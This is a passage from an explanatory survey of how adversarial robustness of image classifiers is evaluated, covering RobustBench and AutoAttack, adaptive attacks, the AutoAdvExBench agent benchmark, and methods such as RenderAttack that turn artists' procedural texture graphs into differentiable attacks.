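- Randomised models, which may give different answers to the same image. This makes gradients noisy, and even "robust accuracy" needs another definition.
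- Models that solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They considered reliable scores more important than accepting every defence, and they offer to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

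Some models that satisfy the rules still score too high. A common warning sign is that an attack without gradients does better than attacks with them, so AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. When the 2021 paper appeared, Xiao's defence was the only entry flagged this way. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one, and the defence's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Its designers had reported 52.4%, so AutoAttack had exposed most of the overestimate but not all of it. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy found with any attack.

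Researchers can see which ideas work when many models are tested in the same way. Croce and colleagues found that the top entries were all variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved by methods such as extra data and averaging the model's weights. More elaborate defences had not performed better.

RobustBench has grown unevenly since 2021. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 models on the L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10, up from 63 in 2021, and 30 on the one for ImageNet, up from six. The L2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had grown only from 18 to 20. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the count date from 2024, which suggests competition on that dataset has slowed.

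Researchers still use the collection as a reference set. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reported results for seventeen additional ImageNet models from RobustBench, using both a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger test, and it sometimes changes the order of the models. Under PGD, a WideResNet from 2024 scored 48.4% and a small XCiT model from 2022 scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet lost its lead, scoring 42.4% to the XCiT model's 43.1%, a difference of only seven images in 1,000.

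### Which searches are worth running

AutoAttack's designers chose its four components themselves, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to assemble such ensembles automatically from the same parts. To find the best search methods, Cinà and colleagues compared the 102 implementations in AttackBench under equal conditions. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and allowed each attack at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to get an answer or backward to get a gradient. Limiting steps instead would have been less fair, because some attacks make several queries per step.

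They score attacks by a measure called optimality. For each attack, they draw a curve of the model's accuracy as the size of the allowed change increases. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner, leaving a smaller area under it. They then construct an ideal attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change that any implementation found. The score on one model is

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the ideal attack)

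where ρ is the model's accuracy without any attack and ε₀ is the size at which the ideal attack fools it on every image. If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 2, their product is 1.8. An attack with an area of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the ideal one, would score 1.08/1.20, or 90%. The final score is the average over all the models.

Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments in all, although the breakdown they give, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, adds up to 650. They conclude that only a few implementations outperform the rest. How true this is depends on the norm, as their CIFAR-10 scores show:

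| Norm | Best attack | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | EAD, 70.0% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | FMN, 90.8% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | PDPGD, 90.8% |

Choosing the wrong attack would be a serious mistake for L0, but several attacks are almost equally good for L∞, the norm most benchmarks use, where a version of AutoAttack's targeted APGD ranks first. No attack reached 100% for any norm, which is still a reason to combine several.

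The comparison also gives advocates of small sets an argument about quality control. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, the original code for APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib uses DLR by default. One default setting can evidently make a leading attack look poor, even one that hundreds of researchers could inspect. Anyone who assembles a hundred new attacks risks a similar mistake in each.

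### What an Lp leaderboard leaves out

The main objection to a standard Lp test is that even the most thorough search provides no direct evidence about changes outside the test's norm, such as snow. Croce and colleagues accept this, calling robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient and warning that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

They do have some evidence that the scores carry over to other conditions. Among their CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on pictures from other sources and pictures with common corruptions such as noise and blur. But nobody had optimised those corruptions to fool the models, so the result is weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

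They also list adversarial patches, optimised versions of common corruptions and a broad set of unseen perturbations as possible additions to RobustBench, provided each first becomes widely accepted. They therefore disagree with the builders of larger benchmarks mainly about whether anyone can yet test other kinds of change to the same standard, and less about whether those changes matter.

### Attacks designed for one defence

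Other specialists think even AutoAttack relies too much on a fixed procedure, and want an adaptive attack for each defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2018) compares a final test with such an attack to evaluating a model on data it has not seen in training. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker has to adapt to the new version.

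Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The field had already improved by then. Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen, using techniques that were already well known and staying within the threat models that the designers had chosen. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

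| Defence | Accuracy in the earlier adaptive test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

The earlier tests had different flaws. Mixup Inference blends each image with others at random before classifying it. The original evaluation averaged several adversarial images, but each came from a weak attack, and averaging weak attacks does not produce a strong one. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending, accuracy fell to within 1.4 points of that of the same model without the defence.

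ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The designers' main attack did not properly allow for this randomness. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step made the attack far more effective. The defence made the model weaker: ME-Net with adversarial training had 32% accuracy under attack, whereas adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%.

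Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that it would withstand attack, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But the loss in the designers' own attack rewarded raising the scores of all the wrong detectors, when raising one was enough, so the attack wasted much of its limited budget. Another defence's designers used a version of PGD that omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

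In all these evaluations, the attack did not fit the defence. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each defence's paper and code, formed hypotheses about where it might fail, wrote a loss to exploit the weakness, and revised it when the attack fell short. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

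"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that a fixed attack tool is not enough to evaluate defences. It cites an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which holds that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences the paper studies, and on two of these it only partly succeeded where the paper's own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious images instead of classifying them.

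The same reasoning counts against relying on large numbers of attacks. All the attacks in ImageNet-UA follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could defeat all of them at once. Adding a hundred more gradient attacks would not help, even if each changed the image in a different way.

### Scores that cannot be compared

Adaptive attacks are good for refuting a claim of robustness but poor for ranking models, because the result depends on how skilled the attackers are and how long they keep trying. Tramèr and colleagues stopped their attack on Mixup Inference after 50 steps because the defence is slow to run, and they thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower its accuracy further. Their figures for Asymmetrical Adversarial Training assume that the detectors wrongly reject 5% of ordinary images, which has no equivalent for a model that accepts every image. We therefore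 can't tell from 43.9% and 37% which defence is better.

RobustBench's separate column for the lowest known accuracy is a partial remedy. It records the best available estimate for each model, but a model that many people have attacked may look worse than one that nobody has studied. Adaptive tests find more weaknesses than standard tests, but they don't treat all models alike as standard tests do. Using both, as Croce and colleagues recommend, reduces false claims but still requires an expert for each doubtful case.

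### AI agents as attackers

That work might take less human effort if AI agents could do it. An agent is a language model that can write and run code, look at the results and try again. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues give agents the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and ask for versions of the images, altered within an L∞ limit, that fool the defence. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original value.

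The benchmark contains 75 defences, 24 of which are simplified versions from a course on evaluating defences. The other 51 are real research implementations from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues had selected 211 papers with public code, but they could not get most of the code to run even after spending a few hours on each.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one specially for the task. These are its results with different models, together with those that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, published in the conference version that July:

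| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course material, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so success on tidy exercises is a poor predictor of success on research code.

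The attempts cost little. In the March 2025 version, model fees ranged from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1, and the benchmark took between 24 and 56 hours to run on a machine with one graphics processor. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate, its fees come to roughly $4 for each real defence broken. No fees have been published for Opus 4 or the ensemble, which had higher success rates.

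Much of the difficulty lay in making the defences usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients from 22 and broke 11. It never found the right fix for a defence that gave misleading gradients, which is where Tramèr and colleagues had needed the most judgement. Some defences in the benchmark had already been broken in published papers, so the solutions may have been in the models' training data. This probably did not help much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

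These results probably understate what agents can do now, because they all come from models released by mid-2025 and more capable ones have appeared since. The results already weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Tramèr and colleagues had in mind tools that apply the same attack to everything, whereas an agent can read each defence's code and write a different attack for it.

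Agents could also make adaptive tests more comparable if a benchmark used the same agent and the same budget for every defence. The scores would still depend partly on things other than robustness, and a weak defence could score well because it was written with outdated software. None of the models tested in March 2025 broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library, because they kept calling functions that it does not contain.

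## The case for converting artists' textures into attacks

An AI agent that breaks a defence for a few dollars still searches only the kinds of change that someone has defined for it, and in AutoAdvExBench these were all small changes to pixel values. Hazra and colleagues wanted to make new kinds easy to define, and in 2024 they presented RenderAttack at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Four of the paper's seven authors had also worked on ImageNet-UA, so they knew what building attacks by hand involves.

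They argue that the space of possible attacks outside the Lp family is vast and that manual work has covered little of it. Artists have filled large repositories with programs that generate textures such as rusted metal, leather and brick. If software can turn these programs into differentiable functions, PGD can search their settings for an image that fools a classifier. Each further attack should then take little work, because the artists have already done the creative part.

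Most of the evidence on whether software can do this comes from computer graphics, where researchers had converted texture programs for another purpose.

### What the repositories contain

A procedural texture is an image that a program computes from adjustable parameters. Artists use these textures to cover objects in films, video games and product images. They usually build the program as a graph of small operations, in a tool such as Adobe's Substance 3D Designer. A professional may spend hours or even days on one production-grade graph, according to *End-to-End Procedural Material Capture with Proxy-Free Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Li, Shi and Matusik, 2023). At one working day each, 160 graphs would take an artist about eight months.

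Many artists share their graphs online. *MATch* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) used 88 graphs from two exchange platforms, Substance Share and Substance Source. The graphs generate textures of metal, from polished to battered, as well as skin, fabric, wood, concrete, granite and marble. They are large programs, with an average of 65 nodes, or individual operations, and 335 continuous parameters, according to the *Supplementary Material for "MATch"* (2020). The largest has more than 200 nodes and 2,650 parameters.

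These graphs suit attacks because their parameters can serve as latent variables, so nobody has to invent any. Most graphs can also generate their pattern at any resolution, which should make it easier to move an attack from one dataset to another. Kaufmann and colleagues required this portability of the attacks in ImageNet-UA.

### Generators and filters

A graph contains two types of node. Generators create patterns, such as stripes, bricks or cloudy noise, without an input image. Filters change or combine the images that other nodes produce. For example, Blend mixes two images, Levels remaps an image's tones, and Warp moves an image's pixels in directions determined by a second image. The connections never form a loop, so a computer can evaluate the graph in one pass.

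Shi and colleagues give the example of a leather texture with 43 filter nodes and 127 parameters. Several generators supply the basic patterns, and groups of filters turn these into visual features of the leather. The graph outputs four images, which record the surface's colour, the direction it faces, its roughness and how metallic it is at each point. A renderer then calculates what the leather looks like under a lamp.

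Some of the nodes do much the same thing as attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues built by hand:

| Node | What it does | Similar attack in ImageNet-UA |
|---|---|---|
| Swirl | warps the image in a swirling direction | Whirlpool |
| Vector Warp | warps the image as a map of directions prescribes | Elastic |
| Non-Uniform Blur | blurs each area as strongly as a mask prescribes | Blur |
| HSL | adjusts hue, saturation and lightness | HSV |
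| Blend | mixes two images, if desired with a mask | Mix |
| Edge Detect | marks areas of strong contrast | Edge |
| FX-Map | repeats patterns at smaller and smaller scales | FBM |

Each of these nodes would still need latent variables and a budget to become an attack. But artists' software evidently covers much of the range of effects in ImageNet-UA, including several that have little to do with surfaces.

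### How DiffMat translates a graph

Shi and colleagues built MATch to save artists time and effort. The system takes a photograph of a real surface, picks suitable graphs, and adjusts their parameters by gradient descent until the rendered texture looks like the photograph. Gradient descent requires differentiable versions of the graphs.

They noticed that nearly all filters either combine neighbouring pixels, as a blur does, or change each pixel separately, as a contrast adjustment does. Many image classifiers consist largely of the same two types of operation, so once someone rewrites the filters in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, it can compute gradients through them automatically.

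The rewritten filters make up a library called DiffMat. The first version contains 21 basic nodes and 110 compound ones, out of more than 150 in Adobe's software. The 110 include 32 greyscale versions of other nodes. The basic nodes match Adobe's output pixel for pixel, apart from minor differences in one that simulates embossing.

DiffMat translates a graph in four steps:

1. It reads the graph's file and rebuilds the graph with its own nodes and the original connections. In place of any filter it lacks, it inserts a node that passes the image on unchanged.
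2. It converts the parameters of each node, following rules for that type of node.
3. It traces which nodes contribute to the four output images and removes the rest.
4. It sorts the remaining nodes so that each comes after those it depends on, and writes them out as a Python program.

DiffMat translated all 88 graphs without manual intervention. Shi and colleagues report that this typically took less than a second per graph, excluding the time to prepare the generators' patterns. The human effort had gone into writing the library's 131 nodes. The 88 graphs contain about 5,700 nodes in total, so they reuse the same code many times. The attacks in ImageNet-UA share far less code.

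Translation for an attack can also be less exact than Shi and colleagues needed. An artist needs a translated leather to have the right grain, but a benchmark builder only needs a texture that changes the picture without hiding what it shows, so a missing filter may do no harm.

### Making the generators differentiable

The first DiffMat ran generators in Adobe's software with randomly chosen settings and used the saved patterns as fixed inputs to the filters, instead of translating the generators. Shi and colleagues did this partly because generators take a lot of work to implement and a lot of computation to run. They also thought that changing a generator's parameters mostly gives another piece of the same material, whereas changing the filters can turn matte brown leather into glossy red leather.

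An attacker has more reason to care where the marks fall on a piece of leather, because a scratch across a dog's face might fool a classifier when the same scratch in the background would not. The Fog attack in ImageNet-UA optimises the random numbers that determine its pattern. A straightforward use of the first DiffMat would have optimised only the filter parameters and left the underlying pattern fixed.

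Hu, Guerrero and colleagues (2022), in *Node Graph Optimization Using Differentiable Proxies*, avoided the problem by training neural networks to imitate generators. They trained a separate network for each of six generators, including bricks, stripes and scratches. Together, the six made up most of the generators in 100 graphs they analysed. These networks have gradients even where the original generators have none. They are based on the image generator StyleGAN2, which had to be modified because the unmodified version could produce patterns that the imitated generator could not. The same flaw in an attack would make the perturbation set hard to define, which is close to Kaufmann and colleagues' objection to attacks that use generative models.

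Li and colleagues also note that each network works at only one resolution, does badly with settings outside its training range, and uses about 1,500 megabytes of graphics memory even for a 256 by 256 image. They went back to programming the generators directly, and in DiffMat v2 they reproduced the two nodes that many of the others depend on.

FX-Map is the basis of almost all the noises and patterns in Adobe's software. It draws one or more simple shapes on a canvas, divides the canvas into four squares, draws in each of them, and divides again. After d divisions there are 4^d squares, so ten divisions give 1,048,576. The early, large shapes produce broad features, and the later, smaller ones produce fine detail. The artist can move, rotate or fade each shape, repeat part of the procedure, or switch parts of it off. Depending on these choices, the result may be clouds or a neat row of tiles.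 Li and colleagues had no access to Adobe's code, so they worked out how FX-Map behaves and built their own version. Its output differs from the original's only where random numbers are used.

The other is Pixel Processor, which applies a formula to every pixel. Artists use it for anything from detecting edges to ray tracing. The first DiffMat treated the settings in these formulas as fixed, but the second compiles each formula into PyTorch code that gradients can pass through. The Wood attack in ImageNet-UA also computes a shade for each pixel from a formula, so an artist could probably build its rings with this node.

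Li and colleagues present 50 production-grade graphs that DiffMat v2 translated in full. They describe DiffMat v2 as independent of Adobe's software, but the notes to the public code, mit-gfx's *DiffMat*, list that software as a practical requirement, because reimplementing every generator would take "an unrealistic amount of effort". The library handles only square textures whose sides are powers of two, and only files that contain a single graph without custom subgraphs. Its licence rules out commercial use. A benchmark builder could work around most of these limits, for example by cropping a 256-pixel texture to fit a 224-pixel photograph, but not every graph in a repository will convert automatically.

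### Parameters with and without gradients

PGD can adjust only some of the settings in a translated graph:

| What the attacker might change | Example | Gradient in DiffMat v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous filter parameter | opacity of a Blend node | yes |
| Continuous generator parameter | some settings of the Brick and Stripes generators | yes |
| Parameter that acts as a random seed | "disorder" in the noise Clouds 2 | no |
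| Whole number | number of tiles in a row | no |
| On/off switch | bite marks in a cookie texture | no |
| Intermediate image | pattern passed from a generator to a filter | yes, if the later nodes are differentiable |

The number of bricks in each row of a wall texture must be an integer, so it has no gradient for PGD to follow. Several of the common noise generators in DiffMat v2, including Perlin noise and Clouds 2, have no differentiable parameters. An attack can still use these generators by treating the finished noise image as the attack's latent variables.

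To handle parameters that must be whole numbers, Li and colleagues alternate between two methods. They improve the continuous parameters by gradient descent, then take the whole numbers one at a time, trying each value in its range and keeping the best. The trial-and-error stage usually settles within five rounds. It works because most parameters control separate properties, such as colour and size. It failed on a woven fabric whose whole numbers had to change together to keep the threads aligned.

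Attackers face the same difficulty. When small changes in the attacker's choices make the loss jump, gradient methods get stuck, as Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023) note in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*. They propose alternating between sampling and descent, but this could be slow for a texture attack, because the attacker would have to repeat the sampling for every test photograph. It is simpler to leave the whole numbers, such as the number of bricks, at the values the artist chose. A benchmark builder could also make a separate attack for each number of bricks, but that would increase the number of attacks without adding much variety.

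### From a texture to an attack

Hazra and colleagues state in their abstract that they convert texture graphs into differentiable transformations and optimise them with gradients, building on progress in differentiable material rendering. The abstract does not mention DiffMat or explain how a photograph enters the graph, so the procedure described here is inferred from DiffMat and from the attacks in ImageNet-UA.

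The designer first has to combine the photograph with the texture. The most obvious way is to lay a partly transparent texture over the photograph with a Blend node. The designer could also feed the photograph into a filter, such as a Warp node that bends it with a noise pattern, or use it as the colour of the surface and let the renderer add bumps and shine, as if the picture were printed on leather. Hazra and colleagues describe the artists' graphs as "image perturbations", which could describe any of these methods.

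All three work in two dimensions. *RenderBender* (2024) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering, including attacks on stop-sign recognition, and most of the tools it names reconstruct three-dimensional objects or scenes. A texture laid over a photograph needs no model of the scene, so it works with the ordinary image collections that benchmarks already use.

The attack can then take the general form

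x_adv = B(x, G(θ₀ + δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where G is the translated graph, θ₀ holds the artist's parameter values, δ holds the attacker's changes to them, and B combines the texture with the photograph x. PGD replaces the search that MATch uses. MATch lowers the difference between a texture and a target photograph, while the attack raises the loss of a classifier, but the calculation from parameters to pixels can stay the same.

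DiffMat makes it easy to limit δ. It stores every continuous parameter on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the minimum and maximum that the scale represents, and clips any value outside the range. One budget can therefore apply to hundreds of parameters with different units. But the same change affects some parameters more than others. Moving an opacity by 0.05 may be barely visible, while moving a colour threshold by the same amount may change half the picture.

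The designer can also choose which parameters the attacker may change. Many artists provide a few high-level controls, such as an "age" setting that determines the number of annual rings in a piece of wood. An attacker limited to these would probably produce textures that still look as the artist intended. An attacker who can change all the parameters has more freedom, but the texture may stop resembling the original material. Shi and colleagues could often match a photograph with a graph designed for quite a different material. With a large budget, two graphs with different names might therefore produce some very similar images.

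### An example with three nodes

The following graph is an illustration and not one of the attacks in RenderAttack. It alters the four-pixel grey image used earlier, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), with three nodes:

- Stripes generates a pattern g with two white stripes, (0, 1, 0, 1).
- Levels multiplies the pattern by a brightness h. With h = 0.5, the texture t is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5).
- Blend lays the texture over the photograph with an opacity a, so that x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·t. With a = 0.2, the image becomes (0.40, 0.26, 0.64, 0.42).

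The attacker may change h and a, each by at most 0.03, in steps of 0.01. Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the four pixels of x′ is u = (0.5, 2.0, −1.0, −0.5). Making the second pixel lighter or the third darker would then help the attacker most.

The attacker can't change these pixels individually, so PGD needs the slope of the loss with respect to h and a. The chain rule gives it by multiplying the slopes along each path from a parameter to the loss and adding up the results. Brightness affects a pixel by a·gᵢ, and opacity affects it by tᵢ − xᵢ:

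∂L/∂h = Σ uᵢ · a · gᵢ = 0.2 · (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.30

∂L/∂a = Σ uᵢ · (tᵢ − xᵢ) = −0.25 + 0.60 + 0.80 − 0.05 = 1.10

Both slopes are positive, so PGD raises both parameters. The first step increases the loss by about 0.01 · (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.014. If the slopes stay positive, the search proceeds as follows:

| Steps taken | Opacity a | Brightness h | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | (0.400, 0.260, 0.640, 0.420) |
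| 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | (0.395, 0.265, 0.632, 0.423) |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.52 | (0.390, 0.270, 0.624, 0.426) |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.53 | (0.385, 0.276, 0.616, 0.430) |

A fourth step would exceed the budget, and the projection would undo it.

The loss has no gradient with respect to the number of stripes, because that number can change only in whole steps. Replacing the two stripes with a single wide one, (0, 0, 1, 1), changes the starting image to (0.40, 0.16, 0.74, 0.42). Based on the gradient u, this would lower the loss by about 0.30, so the attacker would keep two stripes. But u is reliable only for small changes, so the attacker would have to run the classifier to be sure.

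Most of the change in this example comes from the artist's texture. The texture darkened the third pixel by 0.16 before the search began, and PGD then darkened it by only another 0.024. The budget limits how far the attacker can move from the artist's texture, not how far the final image is from the photograph. If a model performs poorly on such an attack, part of the cause may be that it does badly on stripes of any kind. A benchmark can separate the two effects by also testing the model on unoptimised textures.

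An attack with two latent variables is also rather weak. The designer could give the attacker more freedom by using the stripe pattern's four values as the latent variables and letting the attacker change each by up to 0.1. In this graph, a change of 0.1 in the pattern changes the pixel by only a · h · 0.1 = 0.01, and every pixel can change independently, so this is an ordinary L∞ attack with a budget of 0.01 on a photograph with stripes.

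Adding a node to a texture's graph can produce a different kind of attack. Suppose a Blur node after the generator replaces each value with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with the last pixel wrapping round to the first. If the attacker changes the pattern by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1), the averages don't change. An L∞ attacker could still make an alternating change to the image, but the texture attacker now can't. Whether a graph yields a new kind of attack therefore depends on how it maps the latent variables to pixels, and two graphs that look very different to an artist may restrict the attacker in much the same way.

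### The 160 attacks and ImageNet-RA

Hazra and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-RA, is the clearest sign that the method can produce many attacks. Its 160 attacks are almost nine times the eighteen new ones in ImageNet-UA, and more than the 88 graphs from the first DiffMat paper and the 50 from the second combined.

The abstract calls the attacks "curated", which implies that someone selected them, but it doesn't give the selection criteria or the number of graphs rejected. If the selection started with 200 graphs, most of the repository is usable and adding more attacks should take little work, but if it started with several thousand, a person or a program had to sort through many failures.

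They report that current robust models have difficulty with ImageNet-RA, and that the benchmark "exposes new regions of attack-space". They also compared leading models and defences, and found directions they consider promising for making models robust to many kinds of attack. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the models, defences or directions, so it can't support a ranking of the models or a comparison with their scores on ImageNet-UA.

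Low accuracy alone would not show that the attacks are good, since a texture thick enough to hide a dog will defeat any classifier. Kaufmann and colleagues checked for this problem by having people label the attacked images. The abstract mentions no such test for ImageNet-RA. Checking and calibrating 160 attacks is also a substantial job.

Running so many attacks also takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues timed ten production-grade graphs at a resolution of 256 by 256. Computing the texture and its gradients once took from 34 milliseconds for concrete tiles to 450 for a patch of ground, with an average of about 150. At that average, an 80-step attack on one image would spend 12 seconds on the texture alone, and running 160 such attacks on 1,000 images would take 22 days on one graphics processor. RenderAttack could take much less time, because an attack may not need all four output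 images and can use simpler graphs. Even so, a benchmark of this size may be practical only with a selection of the attacks or a small set of photographs.

### How far reuse goes

Kaufmann and colleagues had to rewrite the visual effect behind each attack so that gradients could pass through it. The graphics research gives good reason to think that software can do this instead, with programmers writing code once for each type of node rather than once for each effect. This also weakens the objection that every new attack adds another chance of a coding mistake. Most graphs use the same nodes, so testing a few dozen of them thoroughly would check much of the code behind every attack. But an undetected mistake in a common node, such as Blend, would affect many attacks.

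Reuse also lets artists decide what an attack looks like. A researcher who invents attacks may unconsciously favour effects that suit a particular theory or defence, while an artist drawing a rusty pipe isn't thinking about classifiers. And if a benchmark builder picked graphs at random from a repository, a model's average score on them would be a fair estimate of its performance on the rest of the repository. The hand-picked attacks of ImageNet-UA cannot provide such an estimate, and RenderAttack may not either, since curating is not random sampling.

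Even a random sample would represent only what artists choose to share, and artists share what films and games need. The repositories contain a lot of wood, stone and metal, but they were not built to represent what attackers do, such as cropping a logo on a phishing page. Someone could cover those changes by building new graphs from the same differentiable filters, which include nodes for skewing, mirroring and blurring. These graphs would again have to be designed by hand, but the designer would not have to make each effect differentiable.

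The supply of textures can also grow. Artists keep adding to it, and in 2022 a team led by Paul Guerrero trained a neural network to generate new material graphs.

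## Other ways to produce attacks in quantity

Converting artists' textures is one of several ways to get many attacks without designing each from scratch. Researchers have also recombined parts of existing attacks, searched the settings of noise functions and three-dimensional scenes, and used AI systems to write textures or attack code. The largest collection produced in these ways has 576 attacks, but all of them search for small pixel changes. Approaches that add new kinds of change have produced fewer attacks or needed a lot of work per attack.

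### Recombining the parts of known attacks

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took apart eight well-known attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the three gradient attacks of AutoAttack. They described each attack as a set of choices for six parts:

| Part | What it does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | measures how close the model is to an error | cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, DLR, or simply the correct class's score |
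| Saliency map | gives some inputs more weight than others | from the attack JSMA, from DeepFool, or none |
| Norm | turns the gradient into a step | L0, L2 or L∞ |
| Random start | begins the search at a random point near the input | on or off |
| Change of variables | keeps pixel values valid through a formula instead of clipping | on or off |
| Optimiser | decides how each step uses the gradient and earlier steps | plain gradient descent, Adam, or the methods of APGD and FAB |

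Each combination of these options is an attack, so there are 4 · 3 · 3 · 2 · 2 · 4 = 576 attacks. PGD, for example, combines cross-entropy, no saliency map, L∞, a random start, no change of variables and plain gradient descent. Eight of the combinations were the original attacks and 568 were new. Once the parts exist, further attacks take almost no human effort, and a fifth loss function would add another 144.

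To rank the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the budget that each attack used. Their budget can include computing time:

budget = ‖δ‖ + θ · T

where T is the time taken and θ, which they varied from 0 to 2, is the importance of speed. They then constructed an ideal attack that uses, at each budget, whichever attack lowers accuracy most. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and the ideal one, so a smaller score is better. Suppose attack A leaves accuracies of 60%, 30% and 20% at three budgets, and attack B leaves 50%, 40% and 10%. The ideal attack leaves 50%, 30% and 10%. A exceeds this by 20 points in total and B by 10, so B ranks higher even though A is better at the middle budget. AttackBench later used a similar comparison, but chose the best attack for each image instead of each budget.

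None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget, and their ranking depended heavily on the norm and the dataset. Sheatsley and colleagues used seven datasets, three of images and four of numerical data on phishing pages, network intrusions and malware. Rankings were fairly stable when only the importance of speed changed, but not when the norm changed. For L∞, the ranking on handwritten digits carried over almost perfectly to pictures of clothing, and the ranking on one network-intrusion dataset carried over to the other. The ranking on CIFAR-10, the only dataset of photographs, did not carry over to any other.

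Adversarial training could also change how attacks rank. In one test on handwritten digits, with an L2 limit on perturbations and speed ignored in the ranking, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 against an adversarially trained one. Someone who chooses benchmark attacks by trying them on undefended models could therefore pick some of the worst ones for testing defences.

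Some of the new combinations were better than the attacks they came from. On the digits, the best new L2 attack brought accuracy below 1% with half the distortion that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. For L∞, the best new attack improved on the best known one by only 8%, and PGD ranked 49th of 192. But every attack uses one of three familiar norms, so the 568 new attacks are new ways to search for the same kinds of change.

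Recent work has also automated the choice of combination. *WMAttack* (2026) describes a system for testing agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The system searches over attack types, distortion budgets, step counts and restarts. On Atari games, it found attacks that cut the agents' reward by 1.034 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.497 for existing methods. Researchers who test language models also collect and recombine human-written material. *DACE* (2026), for example, crosses twelve risk categories with ten styles, both from earlier work, to get 120 combinations.

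### Noise with a handful of settings

Some noise functions used in computer graphics are much simpler than full texture graphs. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) made attacks from two of them, Perlin noise and Gabor noise.

Perlin noise assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and blends them smoothly in between. If p(a, b) is the basic noise at a point with coordinates a and b, the version used in the attack is

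S(a, b) = Σ p(a · v₁ · 2ⁿ⁻¹, b · v₂ · 2ⁿ⁻¹), for n from 1 to ω

The attacker chooses the frequencies v₁ and v₂, which determine how quickly the pattern varies in each direction, and the number of layers ω. Each layer has twice the frequency of the one before, so more layers give finer detail. A sine function then turns the smooth noise into bands. If the noise rises steadily from 0 to 1 across part of the picture and the sine's frequency is 4, that part shows four cycles of light and dark. The pattern depends on only four numbers: v₁, v₂, ω and the sine's frequency. Gabor noise adds up small striped patches at random positions, and the attacker chooses their number, width, stripe frequency and direction.

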